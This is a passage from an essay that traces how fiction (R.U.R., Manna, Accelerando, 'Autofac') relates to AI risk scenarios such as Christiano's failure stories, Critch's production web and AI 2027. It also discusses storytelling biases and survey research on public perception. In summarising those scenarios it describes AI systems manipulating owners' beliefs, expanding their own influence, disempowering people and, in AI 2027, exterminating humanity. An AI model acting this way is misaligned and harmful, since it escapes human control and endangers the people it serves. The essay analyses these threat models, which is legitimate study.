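3. The scenario and the story draw on the same earlier source.
4. The two only resemble each other.

Naming a story proves that the author knew it, but the argument may still owe it nothing.

### Scenarios that name a story

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) compares about a dozen futures with advanced AI. In one of them, people and machines own property and trade freely. Of the scenarios here, this one draws most clearly on a story. To show how badly it could go for people who own nothing, Tegmark names Brain's novella *Manna* and retells its American half, including the cramped robot-run housing and the contraceptives in the water. Free trade doesn't determine what the owners would do with everybody else, and the novella shows one possibility.

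*The Autofac Era* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, borrows little from Philip K. Dick besides its title. It gives about a 70% chance that nobody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, because researchers won't work out how to give AI motives of its own. In its scenario, AI meanwhile automates almost all mental work in about three years and almost all physical work a year or two later. Many companies run with only one to three people directing them. States pay everyone a basic income from public investments, partly to prevent a revolution, and this arrangement lasts five to ten years, until somebody builds AGI.

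In this scenario the economy runs only because people want things. Dick's settlers have the opposite problem, since his factories keep delivering regardless of what anyone wants. The essay says that the story's details don't matter to its model, and that Dick's factories are closer to a paperclip maximiser. In the comments, a reader who imagines the rich shutting out more and more people mentions *Player Piano* because its treatment of sabotage suggests a subtler form of repression. People on the forum evidently know these works, but this essay uses Dick's story only for its title.

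### The ascended economy

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a scenario much closer to the fiction. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders want a comfortable retirement, and a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each step makes financial sense, and by the end the company has no human staff, managers, owners or customers.

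Alexander also asks how such an economy could start. He imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each taking the other's product as payment. This is a small version of von Neumann's economy without consumers. He doubts that anyone would set it up on purpose. The first companies have to sell to people and the next ones to those companies, so every company should serve people at least indirectly, unless a loop forms by accident.

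He also worries about the distance. If each company in a hundred-company chain gives its customer 99% of what the customer really wants, the people at the end get 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what they want, although no single company has done badly.

The economist Robert Murphy replied within a month in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Consulting by RPM, 2016), which points out that robots can't multiply out of control if people own the iron ore. This is true as long as someone enforces their ownership, and the owners would earn income from the ore, as landowners would from leasing fields to robot owners. That wouldn't help people who own no ore, or the humans in *Accelerando*, whose neighbours ignore their property law.

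Alexander names no novel. He says the post is "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land and adapts *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of copied human minds. Land's essays of the 1990s borrow heavily from *Neuromancer*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, so fiction may have influenced the ascended economy indirectly, though it is hard to tell how much. Alexander doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could form.

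### What Bostrom and Stross had in common

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" came out in 2004, a year after Stross's "Curator" introduced Economics 2.0, and the two works share the unusual idea that a mind's thinking could be divided among agents that trade with each other. Bostrom imagines minds that contract out more and more of their thinking to specialists. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), these minds become less and less distinct as individuals, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18*. In Stross's novel, Sirhan says that joining Economics 2.0 turns a person into a record of deals between separate agents.

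Bostrom adds that such minds might not be conscious, in which case a society could be full of marvels with no one to enjoy them. He calls this "a Disneyland with no children". Stross also leaves it unclear whether the Vile Offspring are conscious.

This is the strongest sign of borrowing from fiction in any of the scenarios, but Stross and Bostrom could both have got the idea from elsewhere. Pamela's phrase "mind children" is the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Bostrom also knew. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that fully automated companies would outcompete those with human managers. Their taxes would support a retired human population, while their offshoots in space would escape human law. These predictions cover much of the economic plot of *Accelerando*, whose first story appeared two years later.

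Reviewers have suggested Ray Kurzweil as another source for the novel. Fourmilab calls its scenario essentially his, and the blog The Stone City wrote in 2005 that the early chapters draw heavily on his *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). But Kurzweil expects people to merge happily with their machines, so he is an unlikely source for Economics 2.0.

Hanson is a better candidate for a link between Stross's fiction and AI risk scenarios. In "If Uploads Come First" (1994), he argued that once people can copy minds, competition among the copies will push wages down towards the cost of running one. Stross's uploads discover the same thing about their labour. In the *Overcoming Bias* post "Stross on Singularity", Hanson says he has long enjoyed Stross's novels, but he made his argument seven years before "Lobsters", so he can't have taken the idea from that story. Hanson, Bostrom and Stross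 also all followed the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists whose mailing list discussed such ideas in the 1990s. Hanson and Stross therefore most likely drew on a common source.

Fiction did supply a name for one later scenario. In Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), Alexander imagines competition so fierce that the surviving agents are tiny, extremely fast and act by reflex. To an outsider, their economy would look like a region of space with different laws of physics. He calls this "Artificial Nature", a term from the novelist Karl Schroeder. He then wonders whether new creatures might evolve within that economy, as Hogan's machines evolve on Titan, and admits that the second half of the post should have been a science fiction story.

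### Scenarios that only resemble the stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe in which machine learning gets very good at whatever people can measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want. He rejects what he calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators. In his scenario, a complaints department could meet its target by making it harder to complain. Dick's factories have a similar fault, since they can test milk for sourness but not for whether anyone wants it. Christiano's investors still own their companies on paper, while advisers manipulate their beliefs about what their money is doing.

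The second half of his scenario is more violent. Training may produce systems with "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, much as competition produces such patterns in economies and ecosystems. These patterns could cause a sudden breakdown.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a "production web" in 2021:

1. Software firms sell tools that advise managers, and the tools work so well that managers let them direct the staff.
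2. Companies with fewer people in the way make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another.
3. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing form a group that needs nothing from anyone outside it.
4. People realise that the group's goals don't include their survival, but by then they depend on it and can't stop it. Its factories use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

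The beginning of Critch's story is very close to *Manna* and the rest to *Accelerando*. He also tells a version in which companies automate engineering before management, and it ends the same way. He tells the story several times, which a novelist could hardly do, to show that the result doesn't depend on the order of events or on one firm's choices.

Christiano then posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months before, and noted that it was similar to Critch's in many ways. The two had apparently reached much the same plot without copying each other, though they belonged to the same small community. Christiano says that, compared with what he expects, controlling AI is harder in his story, society copes better and the outcome is worse, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile.

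*Gradual Disempowerment* develops both men's arguments and otherwise draws mainly on economics and political theory. The scenarios' influence on one another is much easier to trace than any novel's influence on them.

*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by five authors including Alexander, keeps more of the older fiction. It cites trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI as its basis. In the worse of its two endings, American and Chinese companies race to build better AI, and the resulting systems run a robot economy that fills special industrial zones and then parts of the ocean. In 2030 the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons because people occupy the remaining land. They keep some bioengineered creatures that sit in offices happily approving everything and are to humans what corgis are to wolves. Samuel Butler also compared humanity's future to that of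 dogs, but the comparison is too obvious to be evidence of borrowing.

| Scenario | Competition drives it | People can't follow the decisions | Machines attack people | Needs robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascended economy | Yes | Partly | A later risk | Yes |
| *What failure looks like* | Yes | Yes | Possibly, at the end | Not at first |
| Production web | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in factories |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Yes | Yes | No | Not at first |
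| *AI 2027*, worse ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Čapek's robot revolt survives mainly in *AI 2027*, probably in part because scenarios without a revolt need fewer assumptions. A writer who includes one has to explain why the machines attack and how they succeed, whereas competition between firms needs no explanation. Robots that look like people have nearly disappeared, because the writers expect software to take over office work first and see no reason for mining machines to look human.

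### Accelerando as a forecast

The LessWrong essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* (2025) treats a novel about a machine economy as something close to a forecast. It addresses people who expect a slow takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years instead of days. According to the essay, many of them picture only the early part, assuming that defensive technology and a balance of power will keep something like an ordinary economy running, and don't explain what could end the period in which anyone can release an uncontrolled superintelligence.

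The essay calls this future unlikely but says somebody should work it out in full, and notes that Stross more or less has. He wasn't trying to achieve a political outcome, which removes one source of bias, but he needed a story that human readers could follow.

Most of the essay reproduces the news bulletins that open the chapters, leaving out as much of the family plot as possible. According to one bulletin, within ten months most of the computing power added to the solar system will be in machines rather than newborn brains. About two decades later, the number of processors is doubling every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months. In the 2050s, an attack by self-aware corporations pushes humanity from the top. By the eighth decade, Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism.

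According to the essay, most of the technology in the first chapter just about exists now and might become common within one to eight years. But the bulletins aren't careful forecasts. One puts births at 45,000 a day, when the real figure is over 350,000.

A postscript raises three doubts:

- Humans survive too easily. A single group of posthumans that wanted all available matter could take the refugees' homes, and the refugees couldn't defend them.
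- Stross doesn't say whether the Vile Offspring are conscious, so a reader can't tell whether their civilisation is worth anything.
- Once somebody owns all the matter, populations could keep growing until everyone is back at subsistence, an argument the essay takes from Hanson.

Stross then replied in the comments that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than the essay assumed. The narrator is Aineko, who only looks like a cat because that makes people easier to manipulate. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the humans in the final chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. Stross repeated the point on the forum Hacker News in May 2026, writing as cstross that by the end "our entire species is extinct" except as simulations or memories.

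If so, the first doubt applies to the essay's reading rather than to the novel, because Stross agrees that humans couldn't survive. Whether the takeoff is "reasonably nice" or an extinction then depends largely on whether the people in the last chapter are real. The essay's author admitted missing this, or perhaps forgetting it. Readers don't have to accept a writer's later explanation, but a story they can read either way is a poor guide to how a slow takeoff ends.

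The commenters spent longer discussing why the posthumans don't spread to other stars. One recalled Stross's reason, that nobody can afford to leave the fast central economy, which would have changed a billion times before a probe arrived. The commenter argued that this reason fails even if every trader is short-sighted. Suppose a distant star will be valuable in a century. A contract due in a century has value just before then, so a contract for that contract has value slightly earlier, and so on back to today. Traders who look only a moment ahead could therefore still pay for the probe.

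The chain works only if traders trust that someone will honour each link. They might not, because Economics 2.0 changes so fast, and this seems to be the best defence of Stross's version. The essay's author replied that a few pioneers who preferred an empty star system to a crowded one would be enough.

Another commenter said that *Accelerando* and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* were meant as warnings, but many readers took them as something to build, and that groups of near-messianic believers in the singularity grew up in the 2000s. The commenter suspects this is partly why Stross stopped writing such books. This is one person's recollection, but Stross has complained of emails from readers who assumed he believed in the singularity. He told the forum that he was "pretty certain" the AI boom would burst within months, but it had not burst more than a year later.

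### Scenarios written as fiction

Some scenarios are short stories. *Life 3.0* opens with one in which a secret team's AI earns money through online piecework, then films, then a network of companies. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes a fast takeover using only kinds of neural network and scaling effects that researchers already knew about. In the story, the AI starts behaving like a paperclip maximiser partly because it has read about one. This influence is more direct than any of the four links, because reading the scenario changes the AI's own behaviour.

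The fiction with the largest immediate effect was probably "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published it on 22 February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) called it "financial fiction" and reported its main numbers, a 38% fall in the S&P 500 and 10.2% unemployment.

The newsletter Frontera summarises the mechanism. As AI improves, companies dismiss white-collar workers, who then spend less. Lower sales squeeze profits, so companies buy more AI to cut costs, and the cycle repeats with no natural brake. The gains go to the owners of computing power, according to Turakhiya (2026) in *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*.

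Two summaries of the crash give different figures. Frontera puts the index's peak near 8,000, and a 38% fall from that peak would leave it at about 4,960. Turakhiya reports a fall of 56%, to 3,500, which may be a worse case that the memo also considers.

The loop has a gap, as the economy of 100 units shows, because the money companies save on wages still belongs to somebody. The crash happens only if a lot of that money sits idle, or if enough mortgages and other debts go bad that banks stop lending. A slump like this is possible, but better AI doesn't guarantee it.

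Shares fell sharply the next day. DePorre's *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (2026) gave the memo as the main reason, but added that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also blamed it for falls in the shares of large technology and financial firms. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, saying the week's dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

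The caution makes sense, because there was other bad news that Monday. A TheStreet Pro columnist noted that the financial media spent most of the day blaming the dispute over President Trump's tariffs, but thought fears about AI mattered more. Investors were already nervous, and the columnist had been discussing those fears for some time. A fairer test would compare the companies the memo mentions with similar companies it doesn't, since tariffs should have affected both groups about equally. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

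None of this coverage links the memo to a novel. Lem's Phools go through almost the same slump, but dismissed workers and unsold goods appear in any textbook account of a depression, so the similarity doesn't show that the memo drew on Lem.

### The case that the scenarios come from economics

The economic argument is older than any of the twentieth-century stories. In an 1821 letter, the economist David Ricardo wrote that if machines did all the work, nobody would be entitled to consume anything unless they could buy or hire a machine. The residents of Brain's terrafoam housing, which he described in 2003, are in this situation. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that automatic machines are the economic equivalent of slaves, and that workers who compete with slaves have to accept slaves' conditions. Apart from its moral language, this is the same argument as the wage ceiling.

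The recorded influence often runs from theory to fiction. Vonnegut's hero credits Wiener by name, and Hanson's argument about uploads came before Stross's version. The scenario writers credit economists and one another far more than novelists. Christiano, for example, compares machine learning with competitive economies rather than with fiction.

The novels would also be a poor source for a mechanism. In a 2005 review of *Accelerando*, the blogger at Bayesian Investor couldn't tell whether Manfred used money, and thought Stross had mixed up two schools of economists. Manfred expects the Chicago School to scream when someone solves the problem of central planning, but the Austrians were the economists best known for saying planners couldn't solve it. Stross never explains how Economics 2.0 works, whereas Critch and Kulveit's group explain why each firm would hand over each decision.

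Fiction's influence on these scenarios is hard to prove because people who write serious papers seldom cite novels, even novels that gave them the idea. Economists had most of the necessary ideas for two centuries but rarely combined them to describe a world without people, and when Alexander tried, Murphy's first reaction was that it couldn't happen. Someone who had read *Accelerando* at twenty might find the same world much easier to imagine. Interviews with the scenario writers about what they read, and when, would help settle the question, though people don't always remember reliably where they got an idea.

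A remark by Ted Chiang, quoted in the online discussion *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), suggests a third answer. He says that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, "what it comes up with is no-holds ...". Chiang meant this as criticism, but it also fits the novelists. Vonnegut had watched General Electric automate a machinist's job, and Stross had worked at a start-up that was growing faster than he could manage. Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he wrote about systems that pursue whatever their makers can measure. Their scenarios may be similar because all three were describing companies they had seen.

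## How storytelling distorts the picture

Vonnegut and Stross both wrote about companies they knew, but each had to turn what he had seen into a plot. A plot needs characters readers can follow and events that build to a climax, and a real economy may have neither. Writers therefore rely on a few habits, each of which skews readers' expectations in a particular direction.

### Heroes, bodies and inventors

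Novels usually follow people who survive and whose choices matter. *Manna* follows Jacob, one of two people who get out of a terrafoam building that houses tens of thousands. One family in *Accelerando* includes a legendary inventor, the ruler of a state near Jupiter and the cat that runs a city on Saturn. Yet the human population is about ten billion, according to a news bulletin reprinted in *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*. Readers who imagine themselves as the hero will overestimate their chances of escaping or influencing the change to an automated economy.

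Machines in stories tend to have bodies and faces. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 write-up of four workshops with more than 150 experts, suggests this is because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, they picture machines doing jobs that humans now do, and film-makers need actors. As a result, readers watch for a robot and may overlook a program. Brain makes this point in *Manna*, where software manages about half of American workers but nobody thinks of it as a robot, because people expect a robot to look like C-3PO, the humanoid in *Star Wars*.

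In these stories, a single inventor or program often causes the whole change. In *Daemon* it is Matthew Sobol, and a reader may conclude that somebody only needed to stop him in time. In Brain's story it is a vision module, because his robots already have legs, fingers and decision-making software and lack only sight. Real abilities have arrived much more unevenly, and software could draft a contract well before any robot could reliably clean a restroom. Someone waiting for one decisive breakthrough could see many small ones without becoming alarmed.

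### Revolts and off switches

In stories, slow change often ends in sudden violence. Čapek's company sells Robots for about thirty years before they rise up, and Vonnegut's engineers run the country for a decade before the riot in Ilium. These endings lead readers to expect a visible enemy and a day when everyone knows something has gone wrong. If the managers of an industry lose influence one decision at a time, there is no such day, and anyone waiting for it will take each year without a revolt as evidence that things are fine.

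Writers also like to give people a document, a switch or a trick that could undo everything, such as Rossum's recipe or the heap of tungsten in "Autofac". The trick often fails or backfires, but even then it suggests that the problem had a weak point somebody cleverer might have used. If 10,000 firms had each replaced their shift managers with software, no single document or switch could reverse the change. Each firm would have to hire managers again, and the first to do so would have higher costs than the other 9,999. Stories with a switch encourage people to put off acting, because they expect to be able to reverse the change later.

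### Missing prices and missing countries

Čapek is unusual in giving enough prices for a reader to check his story. Brain says that the vision module costs $8,000, but not what the rest of the robot costs or who builds millions of them. In Brain's story, half of American workers have service jobs. Replacing them, perhaps 70 million people, would take 35 million robots if each did the work of two people. Factories worldwide have recently installed about half a million industrial robots a year, and at that pace it would take 70 years to replace these workers. Robot makers would expand, but they would first need new plants, motors, bearings and electricity.

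Fiction that leaves out supply chains makes the shift to an automated economy look faster than it could be. Leaving out prices can also make the shift look worse, because falling prices would pass some of firms' wage savings on to buyers.

In these stories, one country usually stands for the world. Jacob wonders what will happen to half of America's workers and hardly mentions workers anywhere else. A robot that cost $3 an hour to run would undercut an American earning $5.15 but not someone elsewhere earning 50 cents, so the jobs that Jacob's friends lose could last much longer in a poorer country.

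A poorer country might have fewer remedies. In *Player Piano* the government taxes the firms that replaced its workers. A country whose factories closed because foreign machines undercut them would have no such firms to tax. A reader who knows only the American version will expect every country to go through the same stages and have the same remedies.

### R.U.R. without the revolt

A single storytelling habit can change how a plot turns out. If Dr Gall in *R.U.R.* refused to alter any Robots, none of them would want to be master over people, and nobody would print the leaflet that orders the killing.

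In Čapek's play, Domin promises nearly free goods within ten years. The revolt reaches the island just as the ten years end, and the Robots kill him before anybody can hold him to his promise. Without the revolt, Čapek would have needed the managers to explain who had been feeding the people who lost their jobs.

Several conclusions of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* would hold without the revolt, since the mass unemployment and the massacres by Robot soldiers did not depend on it. The managers would also be more clearly to blame, because nobody could point to Gall's changes to the Robots.

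The retelling also shows how much power the company would have. The best Robots last about twenty years, so a government with a million Robot soldiers would have to buy some 50,000 a year to maintain its army. At $150 each, they would cost only $7.5 million, but nobody else sells them. The company could gradually disarm any country by refusing its orders, so the people to fear would be the company's shareholders and six men on an island.

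Without Gall's changes to the Robots, *R.U.R.* no longer suggests that machines will come to hate their makers. The Robots never run an economy that piles up goods for nobody, and Primus and the Robot Helena, who owe their feelings to Gall, never start a new family line. Unless births stay at zero, the unemployed end up like the people of Homestead in *Player Piano* or the people in terrafoam in *Manna*, depending on how well somebody decides to support them.

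If there were no revolt, Helena would end the supply of new Robots by burning the recipe, and people would have about twenty years to relearn farming, mining and building. The fire would work as an off switch only because Čapek made a worldwide industry depend on two copies of one manuscript.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that correcting for habits like these isn't enough. He agrees that fiction has particular distortions. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, though such an extinction may be far more likely than a heroic victory over robots.

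Yudkowsky's main objection to treating fiction as a forecast is that a story contains no probabilities. A forecaster can say "I don't know", or give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky parodies a story with probabilities, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

Each detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The same details make the story feel more real, so readers may become more confident in it even though it is less likely.

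Yudkowsky thinks a famous story can do harm even if nobody believes it. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one of an enormous number of possibilities with almost no evidence for doing so. In his view, most of the work in forecasting is deciding which possibilities deserve attention. The question also sets up a fight between people and machines, so people ask who will win and forget to ask what kinds of mind somebody could build.

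Yudkowsky writes that people cite films as if they were historical cases. They know that the war in *The Terminator* never happened, but they ask whether it will happen again. He once caught himself doing this with a novel by Vernor Vinge. When someone used a character to argue that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware.

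This is a strong argument against treating a plot as evidence, but a weaker one against a mechanism that appears in the plot. Anyone can check that a Robot costing three-quarters of a cent an hour would undercut a workman, without trusting Čapek on anything else. Readers can't check the windowless terrafoam rooms in *Manna* in the same way. Yudkowsky does accept that a writer's choices may partly reflect the writer's best forecast, and that they deserve weight to that extent.

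He thinks the worst damage is that other people's stories stop us from using our own imaginations. Researchers have since collected some evidence on this.

### What people take from science fiction

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had cited it.

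When asked to imagine a bad future, the students quickly described uprisings and machine dictatorships. Their good futures were mostly vague, or consisted of smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. The Royal Society suggests that good futures are scarce because a perfect world makes a dull story. *Manna* attempts a utopia, but Max Tegmark retold the novella's dystopian American half in *Life 3.0*.

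Most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Only two called it highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a genuine concern because it sounds like a film. This could easily happen to the idea of an economy without people, since so many of its best-known descriptions are novels. The sample is small and unusual, though, and the students interviewed after ChatGPT came out relied less on films and more on their own experience.

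For the wider public, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and published the results in 2019. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible account and 25% mentioned robots. The survey also asked about eight common ideas of what AI might do, including these three:

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
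|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace the need for people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

In a British survey by Cave and colleagues, more people had heard of machines replacing us than of machines gaining power over us, and more of them worried about replacement and expected it. Even if robot films have taught the British to expect a visible enemy, they haven't crowded out the fear of becoming unnecessary. The comparison is rough, as Cave and colleagues admit, because the question about replacement combined jobs with friendships.

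The survey can't show where people got these ideas. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and all the works they named were films or television series. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which just 19% of respondents had seen none of the listed films, which included *The Terminator*. The novel *Accelerando* has surely reached far fewer people, so any influence it has is probably on the small group of people who write about AI.

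Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but the recent ones have used articles, not stories. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 Americans read about AI and answer questions before and after. Some read passages describing how AI systems "think", and others read the same passages without the human-like wording. The wording made little or no difference to their views on nearly every question. This suggests that portraying machines as human-like distorts judgement less than critics fear, though wording in an article is a much weaker stimulus than an actor on a screen.

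A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and trusted safety testing less, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The articles' content seems to have mattered more than whether they described machines as people.

The Royal Society worries that false fears can draw attention away from problems AI already causes. DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi that tested a similar idea on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained concerned about present harms such as job losses and discrimination even after dramatic warnings that AI might threaten humanity, which suggests that people can worry about both, at least during a survey.

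### What fiction can do that a model can't

Economists have conventions too. Korinek and Suh's model has a single household, which is at least as artificial as a hero who always survives, and it removes the question of who gets the money. A novelist can't leave that question out so easily, because once Jacob has no wages in *Manna*, Marshall Brain has to say where he sleeps.

Fiction can also show how a mechanism works in daily life. Brain explains why his robots need sight by describing someone turning on a light in a dim room. She looks for the switch, works out whether it is a toggle, a button or a dimmer, and uses her eyes to guide her fingers. If she finds no switch, she has to look for a lamp. A statistic about the share of tasks machines can do doesn't show how much even one of the simplest depends on sight.

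In the same chapter, Brain describes a route to automation that the wage ceiling would not account for. Two airline pilots who are secretly terrorists crash their planes into crowded buildings and kill nearly 50,000 people. Airlines then replace human pilots with machines, which is easy because autopilots already do most of the flying. Accidents become rarer, and passengers come to trust the machines more than they trusted people. The pilots lose their jobs because the public is afraid of other humans, regardless of what pilots cost.

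Frightening stories can also be useful. At a Royal Society workshop on earlier technologies, some participants thought fear of nuclear power had helped make safety a concern in the industry. The students in Budapest similarly said that exaggerated films still raised questions about control and dependence.

### Forecasts written as stories

Forecasts in story form, such as *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo, avoid some of these faults. They don't need a survivor as narrator, and their machines are mostly software. They also tend to include figures that readers can check later.

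A scenario follows a single path through the future. If it has thirty monthly steps, each with a 95% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 21% chance of happening. Writers can reduce the problem by including more than one ending, or by telling the story several times with the events in a different order, as Critch did with his production web, but this doesn't help readers who remember only the most dramatic version.

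Vividness may affect how near a danger feels more than it affects opinions. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested software that helps people imagine an episode from a possible future, on subjects that included science funding and satellites but not AI risk. In two experiments, users felt closer to the issue than people who had read an expert's account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. At that size, a typical user felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the readers did. The effect on attitudes was less reliable, and it was larger for satellites, where people's opinions were probably less settled. Few people have a settled opinion about an economy without workers, so a good story might sway them more than it would on a familiar subject.

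*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid near-future scenario and an ordinary magazine article about AI. The texts make different claims, so any difference in the experts' reactions might come from the claims rather than the storytelling. A better test of whether storytelling distorts AI forecasts would give half the readers a story and the other half the same claims as a plain list, then ask everyone how likely each step is and how likely the whole sequence is. A sequence can't be more likely than any one of its steps. If the people who read the story more often rated the sequence as more likely than one of its steps, the storytelling would have misled them.
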